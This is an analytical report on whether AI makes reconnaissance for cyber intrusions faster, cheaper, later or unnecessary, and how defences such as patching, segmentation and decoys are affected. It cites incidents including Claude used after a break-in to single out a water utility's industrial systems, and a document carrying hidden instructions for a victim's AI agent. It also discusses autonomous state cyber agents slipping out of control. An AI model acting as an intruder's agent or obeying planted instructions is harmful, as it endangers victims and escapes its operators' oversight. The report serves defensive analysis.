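In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* stated that intruders were almost certainly already using AI for several purposes, including reconnaissance. This was a safe judgement, since Microsoft and OpenAI had published examples more than a year earlier. It did not cover how many intruders were using AI this way or how much it helped them. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones. It thought AI would give inexperienced criminals and activists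 some help with "opportunistic information gathering", though they were starting from a low level of capability.

The same assessment called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which on the government's scale means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. It is hard to say whether events have proved this wrong. Google described a fully automated attack in November 2026, but the forecast covered only advanced attacks, and people still chose the targets in the best-documented state campaigns.

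In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning about advanced AI. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient.

In November 2026 the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the agency's assessment of the threat to 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's Annual Review published the same month, states that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* that the agency named reconnaissance among the activities AI was accelerating. This goes further than the 2025 judgement,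 which said only that intruders were using AI to enhance reconnaissance, but it gives no measure of how much faster reconnaissance had become.

The review also described it as highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). That wording suggests the agency did not yet regard such use as routine.

### Did serious incidents increase?

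The NCSC's incident figures don't show a surge before autumn 2026. Constantin reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August. It supported the victims in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the previous year, more than double the number a year earlier.

If the agency used the same definition throughout, the number more than doubled and then fell by about 60%. AI models improved in both years, so other causes must account for much of the change. The figures also leave out undiscovered espionage, so they are a poor guide to the stealthiest state-sponsored groups.

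In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or exploitation of a remote service. This doesn't show how the intruders had prepared, because a phishing email can follow weeks of research or none at all.

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

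Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statements. AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply from a low base, or replaced manual attacks, without total exploitation growing as fast as the number of known flaws. The Annual Review's figures stop at the end of August, so they don't include this rise.

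The agency gave no numbers for the rise, but it said that AI attack tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. It also said that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their activity was easy to detect. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the incidents involved automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-facing systems "in quick succession". This is evidence that AI has increased active probing, but it doesn't show whether the intruders had studied the organisations first.

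The NCSC also warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". This is an illustration and doesn't measure time saved, because a key can go unnoticed for years without an intruder spending years looking for it.

### What security companies have found

Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, was more sceptical. Its *2026 State of Security*, published in February 2026, said that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven cyber operations. It described most malicious use of AI as experimentation or marginal gains in efficiency, and gave reconnaissance as one example. It also said that nobody had credibly demonstrated a truly AI-orchestrated operation.

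That last claim appears to conflict with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, but the two companies were partly measuring different things. Anthropic estimated how much of the hands-on work AI did, while Recorded Future placed more weight on whether the operation still needed meaningful human oversight. An operation in which AI does 90% of the tasks can rate highly on Anthropic's measure and still fall short on Recorded Future's because a person approves each break-in.

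Recorded Future based its view largely on a five-level scale of how advanced AI-related malware is, and placed the vast majority of known examples in the bottom three levels. The scale is less useful for judging reconnaissance, because an intruder can use AI to research an organisation's staff without leaving any sign of it in the malware they send later.

Its conclusion may be right about 2025 but a poor guide to late 2026. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that the obstacles keeping criminals from adopting AI were starting to fall, partly because open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed ones. It also reported that hackers were becoming more comfortable adding AI to their existing methods. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, found that state-aligned groups were using AI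 in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of the year. Its examples include China-aligned groups using AI to improve exploits and build malware, neither of which is reconnaissance.

F6, a Russian security company, reported a similar increase in attacks on Russian organisations. *Хакеры посадили ИИ за терминал* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, states that F6 identified nine state-aligned groups that used AI in 2026, compared with isolated cases involving two groups in 2025. The groups' targets included industrial companies, government agencies and the military sector. The findings are useful because most public evidence concerns victims in other countries.

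The count of nine is less reliable than it appears. One of the nine is activity that F6 couldn't attribute to any known group. In that case, the intruders tried to use the victim's own AI agent by sending a document containing hidden instructions for it. For another group, the evidence Antipov describes is a malicious script whose comments looked AI-written.

The only link to reconnaissance is tentative. F6 found that a server connected to a group called PhantomCore hosted a platform for AI-directed attacks, but the platform had not been running during the attack F6 investigated. The company thought PhantomCore might have used it to gather information about potential victims, or in other operations. F6 had not seen a fully autonomous attack and said people were directing the operations.

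### How the sources can mislead

AI developers can see only what happens on their own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* argues that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, because they may choose open models or other providers. Vapor Panda's reliance on DeepSeek's models fits that argument. But the 832 accounts in the study may also be more active than the typical malicious user's, because an account with little recorded activity would not have had enough detail to be included. The 56% figure is therefore not an estimate for all malicious users of Claude, let alone all intruders.

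Reconnaissance is especially likely to be missing from such data because questions about a company's staff or suppliers look like ordinary research. A developer would have little reason to ban an account used only to ask them. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, although a single group can use several.

Security companies rarely see passive research either, and they profit when organisations worry about attacks. Recorded Future follows several chapters of its report with descriptions of its own products, and promotes one as enabling defence "at machine speed". Its cautious verdict on 2025 runs against its commercial interest, which makes the verdict somewhat more believable. Alarming claims from companies that sell protection deserve more scrutiny, particularly if they come without numbers.

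The NCSC isn't selling a product, but it relies partly on victims to notice and report attacks. They are more likely to do so when attackers use noisy AI tools, so the rise the NCSC saw may overstate the growth of AI-assisted intrusions relative to quieter ones. The NCSC also has a reason to warn early, because warnings are most useful if organisations act on them before the attacks begin.

These sources are also not fully independent. Anthropic's study and Antipov's article both discuss GTG-1002, which is probably the contested case that Recorded Future mentions without naming. All three agree that AI's role is growing, but they may be relying on the same campaign.

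### The missing measurement

None of these studies, assessments or company reports measures how long reconnaissance took before and after a group adopted AI. The speed figures published for recent campaigns don't show this either, because most of them leave out the preparation. The closest thing to a baseline is the roughly 23 minutes Heiding and colleagues needed to research a person by hand, but that figure covers individuals, not whole organisations.

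A better measurement would compare the time between a group's first research on a target and its first attempt to get in, for similar targets researched with and without AI. AI companies sometimes have a record of the research, and victims or security firms may have a record of the attempt. Google's tracing of UNC6418's phishing campaign shows that it is possible to connect the two.

Even this comparison could miss an important increase in the number of targets a group studies. If a group once spent a month studying one ministry and now studies ten in a month, the time between its first search and its first attack would be the same.

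## Could reconnaissance become unnecessary?

People often conflate four claims about AI: that it makes reconnaissance faster, makes it cheaper, moves it later in the campaign, or eliminates it. Suppose one member of a group used to spend four weeks studying a ministry before breaking in, then another week learning about its network from inside. The invented figures below show what each claim would mean for this group.

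| | Time before entry | Staff time before entry | Staff time learning after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Faster | 4 days | 4 days | 1 week |
| Cheaper | 4 weeks | 1 day | 1 week |
| Moved | 1 day | 1 day | About 5 weeks |
| Gone | None | None | 1 week |

Faster reconnaissance usually takes less staff time too, but an agent working slowly in the background can save staff time without making reconnaissance faster. If reconnaissance moves elsewhere, a person or system still has to do it. It disappears only if the group no longer needs the information or already has it.

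### Faster and cheaper

There is good evidence that AI has made active probing faster, but very little that it has sped up the rest of reconnaissance. The published speeds mostly leave out the time spent choosing a target and researching its staff.

The evidence on cost is better, at least for individuals. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, automation replaced about half an hour of a person's work with an email costing four cents. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued more broadly, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), that the main danger of advanced AI in this field was that it could drastically cut the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They proposed tracking this the way economists track inflation, by repricing a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

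Their examples of expensive stages were finding unknown software flaws, turning them into working attacks, and carrying out sophisticated deception. They didn't include reconnaissance, although they thought AI showed significant potential there and that existing tests neglected it. If they were right to leave it out, even free reconnaissance would cut the total cost of an attack only modestly.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack to estimate where AI helps attackers most. In their estimates, AI helped most with three of ATT&CK's 14 tactics (getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage), and reconnaissance was not one of them. This is weak evidence that AI helps less with reconnaissance, because the estimates depended on AI models' scores in two benchmarks of hacking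 tasks, neither of which involves researching an organisation's staff. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine attack models, and the researchers advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets the probability that reconnaissance succeeds at 1.00 for every kind of attack it covers. This assumption is reasonable if a determined intruder can always find out enough to make an attempt. Under this assumption, AI can't make reconnaissance more likely to succeed. It can only let intruders do it sooner, for less money or against more organisations.

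### Learning after entry

Some state-sponsored groups were doing part of their reconnaissance after entry before AI agents existed. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds. FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021) put the number of affected customers at about 18,000 and described the intruders as "likely Russian in origin". In later testimony, the FBI said that, of more than 16,000 affected customers, the intruders went further into the systems of only nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations.

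The SolarWinds intruders followed up fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations they could have entered. They got access first and selected at least some of their targets afterwards. They still had to choose SolarWinds itself, though, and may have had particular agencies in mind from the beginning.

The American and British advisory *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC-UK, 2024) describes a similar mixture at Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency behind Midnight Blizzard. The service pursues "targets of intent", such as governments and defence contractors, for intelligence. It also has "targets of opportunity", which can be almost any organisation. It finds these by scanning the internet for weaknesses and uses them to host its operations or reach other victims. In 2023 it used the accounts of small businesses to send deceptive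 messages to government agencies, technology firms and others. The small businesses were largely interchangeable, unlike the organisations it approached through them.

AI could extend this pattern by making it cheap to study every victim after entry. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple model of a criminal's earnings:

*value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the weakness*

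Studying each victim is non-scalable in Herley's sense, because the work grows with the number of victims. Criminals therefore tend to do the same thing to everybody, such as locking files and demanding a ransom. Carlini and colleagues argue that a language model could read what is on each victim's machine and work out what is valuable there. An attacker could then learn about each victim in detail while still attacking many.

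Researchers tested part of the idea on half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company whose messages are a standard research collection. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its answers were right. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its answers were right. Running a language model on the whole collection cost between $60 and $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The emails have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which could have made the task easier.

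Carlini and colleagues limited their argument to criminals. They thought states already had the resources they needed and would gain little from the models of May 2025. The GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed six months later, undercut that judgement. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the argument without limiting it to criminals. It predicts that agents will identify a victim's most valuable systems after entry and reduce the extra cost of each customised attack, but it doesn't measure the reduction.

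The best real example so far is a break-in at a Mexican water utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to gather information about it. Within hours of the entry, Claude identified one server as a link to the systems that control physical equipment and rated it an important target, although the intruder had shown no previous interest in such systems. The attempt to reach those systems failed.

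In this case, AI supplied knowledge that the intruder apparently lacked, after the break-in. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, writes that the same work takes a person "considerably longer" but gives no figure. The case also doesn't show that Claude could have operated the equipment, because recognising that a server matters is much easier than knowing what will happen if someone interferes with it.

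Agents in some tests now start without a map of the network, including those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). In both papers, however, the researchers choose the network and provide a starting point.

### The argument that the stage will disappear

This evidence suggests that intruders could skip reconnaissance, break in wherever possible and leave agents to work out what each victim is worth. Opportunistic intruders never needed a profile of each victim, and agents can increasingly learn what they need after entry. Much of the remaining information is already in scanning services, brokers' databases and collections of stolen logins, where an intruder can look it up. Old information can also stay useful, as with the Greek mail server keys that still worked years after somebody had copied them.

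Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) gives the fullest argument that AI could take over the entire kill chain. They define a MAICA as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state, and their main worry is that a state could lose control of one. They argue that such agents are feasible by going through the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's model and citing research or a reported case of AI helping with each. For reconnaissance, they cite language models that collect, translate and summarise public data and outline network structures, work that they say used to take analysts days.

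The paper concludes that specialised AI tools could already complete every stage except the last with little or no human help, but that there was no reliable system to plan an operation and direct the other tools. It acknowledges that such a system was only a possibility in 2025, and that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a MAICA.

Having a tool for each stage doesn't show that the tools work together, because each must be able to handle errors from the one before. This objection has become much weaker since 2025, because AI agents have completed long attacks in AISI's ranges and, in November 2026, Google described a fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers.

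More basically, the paper does not show that reconnaissance could disappear, because the system it describes still performs it. A state gives the system a goal, and the system gathers information about its targets before trying to get in. Automating all seven stages would remove most of the human work, but the stages would still take place.

Dubber and Lazar come closer to the stronger claim when they answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for real operations. They argue that computer networks are easier for a machine to interpret than the physical world, because network traffic follows precise rules and carries labels that identify it. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though they could not adapt to their victims.

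Those programs are good evidence that an attacker can do enormous harm without studying each victim, but much weaker evidence about targeted intrusions. A label on network traffic may show that a message is an email, but not whether the sender influences a government's negotiating position.

A more recent example shows both the appeal and the limits of attacking without reconnaissance. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, published by the FBI, CISA, NSA and their partners in December 2025, describes groups that break into systems to make a political point. They mostly picked victims that were easy to reach and looked up who they were only afterwards. Some of the groups had links to the Russian state, and the agencies thought a Russian military intelligence unit had probably supported the creation of one of them.

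The groups caused harm, including some physical damage, but they often misidentified their victims, misunderstood the industrial processes they interfered with and couldn't predict the effects. The most common result was that operators temporarily couldn't see their equipment on screen and had to manage it by hand. That may satisfy a group that wants publicity, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to stop a particular power station on a particular day.

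### What a state still has to find out

A government has to decide whom it wants to spy on or disrupt, and in the best-documented AI campaigns, people still made that choice. Even the SolarWinds intruders, who could choose their targets after gaining entry, needed some reason to pursue about a hundred organisations and leave thousands of others alone. An AI agent could turn a broad aim into a list of organisations, but that would still be reconnaissance as Hutchins and colleagues define it, because they include target selection.

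Intruders also need facts that are private or that change. If public information doesn't distinguish between two possibilities, reasoning alone can't determine which is true. Suppose 70% of similar companies use one supplier for a service, 30% use another, and none of them reveals which. Without more information, even the best model can do no better than guess the more common supplier every time, which will be wrong for 30% of the companies.

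Small error rates also add up when an intruder needs several facts, for example to profile one person. If a model infers ten independent facts with 95% accuracy each, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Accuracy for each fact | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
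| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The chance of getting every fact right depends mainly on the expected number of mistakes, which is the number of facts multiplied by the error rate. Ten facts with a 5% error rate and 50 facts with a 1% error rate both give an average of half a mistake and about a 60% chance of making none.

Real errors aren't independent, so if each of the ten facts has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is somewhere between 50% and 95%. It would be 95% if one misunderstanding caused all the mistakes, so that the facts were always right or wrong together, and 50% if no two mistakes ever happened together.

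The intruder may not need every fact to be right. If each of ten facts has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting at least nine right is 91%. How much one mistake matters depends on the operation.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how misleading such calculations can be. Multiplying its estimates for the separate stages of one kind of attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, yet the paper also treats Claude Mythos Preview's results in AISI's range The Last Ones as evidence for a rate of 60%. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. The gap may be partly because an agent in a range can often recover from a mistake, whereas multiplying the stage estimates treats any failure as final.

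How much a mistake matters in a real intrusion depends on who makes it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of a criminal's attempts fail because the model invented something, the criminal loses only about 10% of the potential earnings. A state-sponsored group interested in one ministry can't make up for a failed attempt with successes elsewhere, and the failure may alert the ministry.

Defenders don't always notice an attacker's wrong guesses, though. Dubber and Lazar cite four large breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes of data left the victims' networks without timely detection. Those cases involved data theft rather than wrong guesses, but they suggest that organisations with poor monitoring can miss even conspicuous activity.

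### Preparing to cut off electricity

Knowledge of a particular victim is likely to matter most in attacks that cause physical disruption. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official American account, states that the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, "probably following extensive reconnaissance of the victim networks". It relies on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations because the American team couldn't examine the technical evidence itself. In 2021 the US government attributed the attacks to Russian state actors.

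Sources differ on how long the preparation took. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces it to phishing emails in May 2014, which probably gave the intruders their first access 575 days before the power cut. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the intruders had been inside the networks for at least six months. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of a report by North America's electricity reliability body, dates the start of reconnaissance to about six months before the attack and adds that this work gave the intruders a sophisticated understanding of the networks that control the grid.

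The sources call this reconnaissance, but much of it took place after entry and so counts as discovery. The case suggests that an intruder who wants a coordinated physical effect has a lot to learn about the victim at some point, but it is poor evidence that a long study must come before the break-in. Even then, engineers restored power in about six hours by going to the substations and operating them by hand.

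The 575 days also don't measure how much work the attack required, because the intruders may have spent months doing nothing, pursuing other aims or waiting for a suitable moment. AI might shorten the reading and mapping within that period without making the attack happen sooner.

Attacks in Poland ten years later show how much preparation can vary. On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, the intruders studied the wind and solar sites after getting into their networks, then planned the damage. They had been inside the heat and power plant's network for a long time and had stolen sensitive operational information, but security software blocked their destructive program. The manufacturer was an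 opportunistic target unconnected to the others. Electricity production and heat supplies continued.

The intruders also attacked a smaller heat and power plant that day. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that the intruders had spent a week studying the plant's network from inside. They stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and customers didn't lose heat or electricity. One part of the attack failed, most likely because the intruders' reconnaissance was incomplete.

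The difference between a week in Poland and six months in Ukraine doesn't show that preparation has become faster. The Polish intruders attacked one plant and caused a brief outage, while those in Ukraine coordinated a power cut across three companies. CERT Polska also saw signs that the Polish intruders had identified important systems at the plant earlier, so the week may not cover all their preparation. In its follow-up, CERT Polska doesn't attribute their speed to AI.

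### Do better models weaken the case against?

Better models weaken some of these objections more than others, and they hardly affect the need to choose a target. A government could give an agent a broader goal and let it make more of the choices, but that depends on how far the government trusts the agent and how much it cares about hitting the wrong organisation. Dubber and Lazar expect competition between states to push them to use such systems before fully testing them. People may then do less of the choosing, but the agent will still need information to choose well.

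Newer models will probably overcome some of the limits of inference. They can get more out of faint clues, as GPT-5 did when it matched anonymous film fans from only two ratings. But Lermen and colleagues could reconnect very few people who had revealed little about themselves. Models should keep improving at using evidence that older systems failed to use, but they will still have to guess when the evidence doesn't exist, as with the two suppliers. They may get better at identifying which of their answers are guesses.

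Fewer errors would greatly help operations that depend on many facts. If accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, the chance of getting all ten of ten independent facts right would rise from about 60% to about 90%. The remaining mistakes could still give an intruder away, particularly as evasion has barely improved in Irregular's tests.

It is hardest to say how quickly AI will reduce the preparation needed for cyberattacks with physical effects. Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which suggests that lack of technical skill is becoming less of an obstacle. But Dragos wrote in 2026 that it had not found AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure in the real intrusions it investigated. In the Mexican case, AI found the industrial systems quickly but couldn't get into them.

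## Which defences would change?

Some defences work only because an intruder has to study an organisation from outside, while others block an attempt regardless of how the intruder prepared, or limit the damage afterwards. The table shows how each is likely to be affected if AI makes reconnaissance faster or moves it inside the network.

| Defence | What it is for | If reconnaissance gets faster | If it moves after entry |
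|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for probes from outside | Warning of an attempt | Loses value | Loses most of its value |
| Obscurity | Not being worth an intruder's time | Loses value | Loses value |
| Publishing less about staff and suppliers | Withholding useful facts | Depends on the fact | Loses value |
| Taking systems off the internet | Removing ways in | Gains value | Gains value |
| Faster patching | Closing known weaknesses | Gains value | Gains value |
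| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Making a stolen password useless by itself | Gains value | Little change |
| Dividing the network | Limiting what one break-in can reach | Little change | Gains value |
| Decoys inside the network | Misleading and exposing intruders | Little change | Gains value |
| Detection and response inside the network | Removing intruders before they do harm | Gains value, if the response is fast enough | Gains value |

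No published study appears to have measured these shifts, so the last two columns are inferences from how each defence works.

### Early warning

Defenders who notice someone probing their servers may have time to fix weaknesses or alert their staff. The value of that warning depends on how long the probing lasts before the break-in and how reliably it predicts one.

Probing was an unreliable warning sign long before AI agents, because scanners constantly probe everything on the internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran at ten internet addresses. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, or roughly 9,000 per address per day. The researchers had made the servers easy to find and tempting to attack, so an ordinary company might see far fewer attempts. Even so, a security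 team can't treat every probe as the start of a targeted intrusion.

AI-driven tools are easier to detect because they often produce sudden bursts of activity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to watch for such bursts. But these tools also leave defenders less time to act. The FBI said some Artex intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator access in under three hours, so a warning that might once have given a defender days could now give an hour or two. According to Martin, the NCSC also cautioned that the activity may not stay easy to detect if later tools are designed more for stealth.

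Passive research gives the target no warning at all, however long it takes.

### What an organisation can keep to itself

MITRE's *Pre-compromise* (2020) lists what defenders can do about an intruder's preparations. It treats nearly all reconnaissance, even active scanning, as happening outside the organisation's defences, where preventive controls can't easily stop it.

MITRE advises organisations to minimise the amount and sensitivity of the data that outsiders can get. They can do this by regularly reviewing their job adverts, websites and social media, and by teaching staff to avoid leaks.

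The phishing test at TU Braunschweig gives a rough idea of how much removing public information might help. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10% of recipients, while generic emails to similar people got about 6%. Suppose the university had removed enough information to make every personalised email generic. If an intruder emailed 50 people and each decided independently, the chance of at least one click would fall only from 99.5% to 95%. Trimming long profiles might achieve even less, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least often.

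Withholding a fact, such as a supplier's name, helps more when no other source reveals it, because even a better model then cannot reliably infer it.

Removing facts that are already public is less effective, because data brokers and web archives may keep copies. Many organisations also have to publish some names so that customers, journalists or citizens can reach the right person. An intruder who gets into the network may also find a staff directory with names that the public website leaves out.

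### Obscurity

An organisation that relies on obscurity assumes that nobody will bother to examine it closely. That was a reasonable bet for most organisations under the economics Herley described. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks it no longer is. Skilled intruders used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while other organisations faced routine automated scanning. AI agents are cheap enough to go through any organisation's custom-built applications, forgotten web addresses and even archived versions of its website.

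Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means leaving attackers able to reach only the capabilities that people need for their jobs.

His argument is about what intruders now have the resources to do, and doesn't show that they have started examining everyone. The targets in the best-documented state campaigns were still mostly ministries, defence firms and other organisations with obvious intelligence value. A small firm that holds nothing of interest to a government is probably still a less likely target, but intruders may use it to reach somebody else. Russia's foreign intelligence service used small businesses' accounts in this way in 2023. A small firm would therefore be unwise to assume that nobody will notice a forgotten server.

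### Closing the ways in

Taking a system off the internet removes a way in, whether an intruder would have found it through weeks of research or a five-minute scan. Disconnection is therefore more dependable than hiding information about the system, although both reduce the attack surface. CISA puts disconnection first in its list of actions and recommends adding other protections around systems that an organisation can't disconnect because customers or remote staff need them.

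Patching means installing software updates that fix known weaknesses. Once a software maker publishes a fix, organisations have to install it before intruders exploit the weakness. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google found an AI framework that acted without human input to exploit flaws that already had patches.

Faster attacks make faster patching more valuable. Suppose an organisation takes 14 days to install a fix and intruders take 10 days to start exploiting the flaw. The organisation is then exposed for four days. If AI lets the intruders start after one day, the exposure grows to 13 days. If the organisation then cuts its own delay to three days, the exposure falls to two days. Patching doesn't help against a flaw that only the intruder knows about, but the recent Artex campaigns mostly didn't need such a flaw.

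Phishing-resistant sign-in becomes more valuable as AI gets better at writing convincing deceptive messages, because its protection doesn't depend on employees noticing that a message is false. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In phishing-resistant versions, such as passkeys, that proof works only on the genuine website, so an employee can't give it to an imitation by mistake.

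Phishing-resistant sign-in protects people's accounts, but organisations also have to find and replace old keys that programs use to identify themselves. The Greek mail server keys that still worked years after somebody copied them were keys of this kind, and staff training would not have protected them. CISA recommends phishing-resistant sign-in but doesn't estimate how many of the intrusions it has seen would have been stopped by it.

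### Defences inside the network

Segmentation divides a network with internal boundaries so that a break-in at one part doesn't open the rest. MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations* recommends it for isolating sensitive systems and for separating internet-facing services from the internal network. The principle of least privilege gives each account and program only the access it needs. Both become more valuable if attackers shift their reconnaissance to after entry, because they then have more to learn from inside the network and each boundary limits what they can see.

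Evidence from AI-driven intrusions is mixed on how well network boundaries work. The intruder at the Mexican water utility failed to reach the industrial systems, but one failure doesn't show how much a network boundary contributed. In AISI's range The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview got through all four sections of the network in some runs, but nobody was defending it. Boundaries probably delay a capable agent more than they stop it, so their value depends on whether defenders use the delay to respond.

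An intruder who is still learning about a network creates activity that its owner can record. Responding in time is harder. According to Zorz, Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. That might be soon enough in an intrusion that takes three hours, but it would be too late in Google's fastest case, in which the intruders gained deep access in 15 minutes.

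AI is only one reason defenders have less time. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, on how long a group that breaks into a network takes to pass its access to another group. The median time fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Binary Defense attributes the drop to the first group installing the second group's malware in advance, which needs ordinary automation rather than AI.

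CISA's solution is to make some of the decisions beforehand. It advises organisations to name the people who may act during an incident, and to approve and test the actions they can take. An organisation could also let software isolate a machine automatically. A simple rule for when this is worthwhile is:

*p × L > C*

Isolating a machine after an alert is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is genuine, multiplied by the loss that isolation would prevent, is at least the cost of the interruption. Suppose isolation would prevent a $200,000 loss. If isolating a laptop costs $500, it is worth doing even when only one alert in 400 is genuine. If stopping a production line costs $100,000, at least half the alerts need to be genuine. Automatic isolation therefore suits ordinary office machines better than those in a factory or hospital, where a false alarm can do serious harm.

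### Decoys

Decoys can make alerts more reliable. They are fake machines, files or accounts that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. Simple decoys, used in large numbers, imitate real machines when an intruder scans a network, while elaborate fake systems called honeypots hold the intruder's attention later.

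The best evidence comes from the Tularosa study, which *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* describes as the largest experiment on defensive deception with human subjects. The participants were professional testers, whose job is to attack networks with their owners' permission. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same imitation network, which had 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans but which nobody could break into. The researchers told some people in each half that there might be deception on the network.

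Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 participants.

| Decoys on the network? | Told of possible deception? | Participants | Average successful exploits reported | Average alerts for attacks on real machines through one well-known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
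| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants reported far fewer successes on networks with decoys. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's overall average for those networks, 1.4 successes, is lower than the average for either of the two groups it combines. Other measures were also lower with decoys present. Participants targeted an average of 23 real machines instead of 32. Six participants showed evidence of copying valuable files, compared with 13 on the networks without decoys, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

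The decoys still worked when participants were told about the deception. Those who had been told set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think some of the informed participants went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote afterwards that they had probably wasted a lot of time on it. The later analysis of the study's network traffic also found that decoys worked better when people knew about them, and suggested that the effect lasts.

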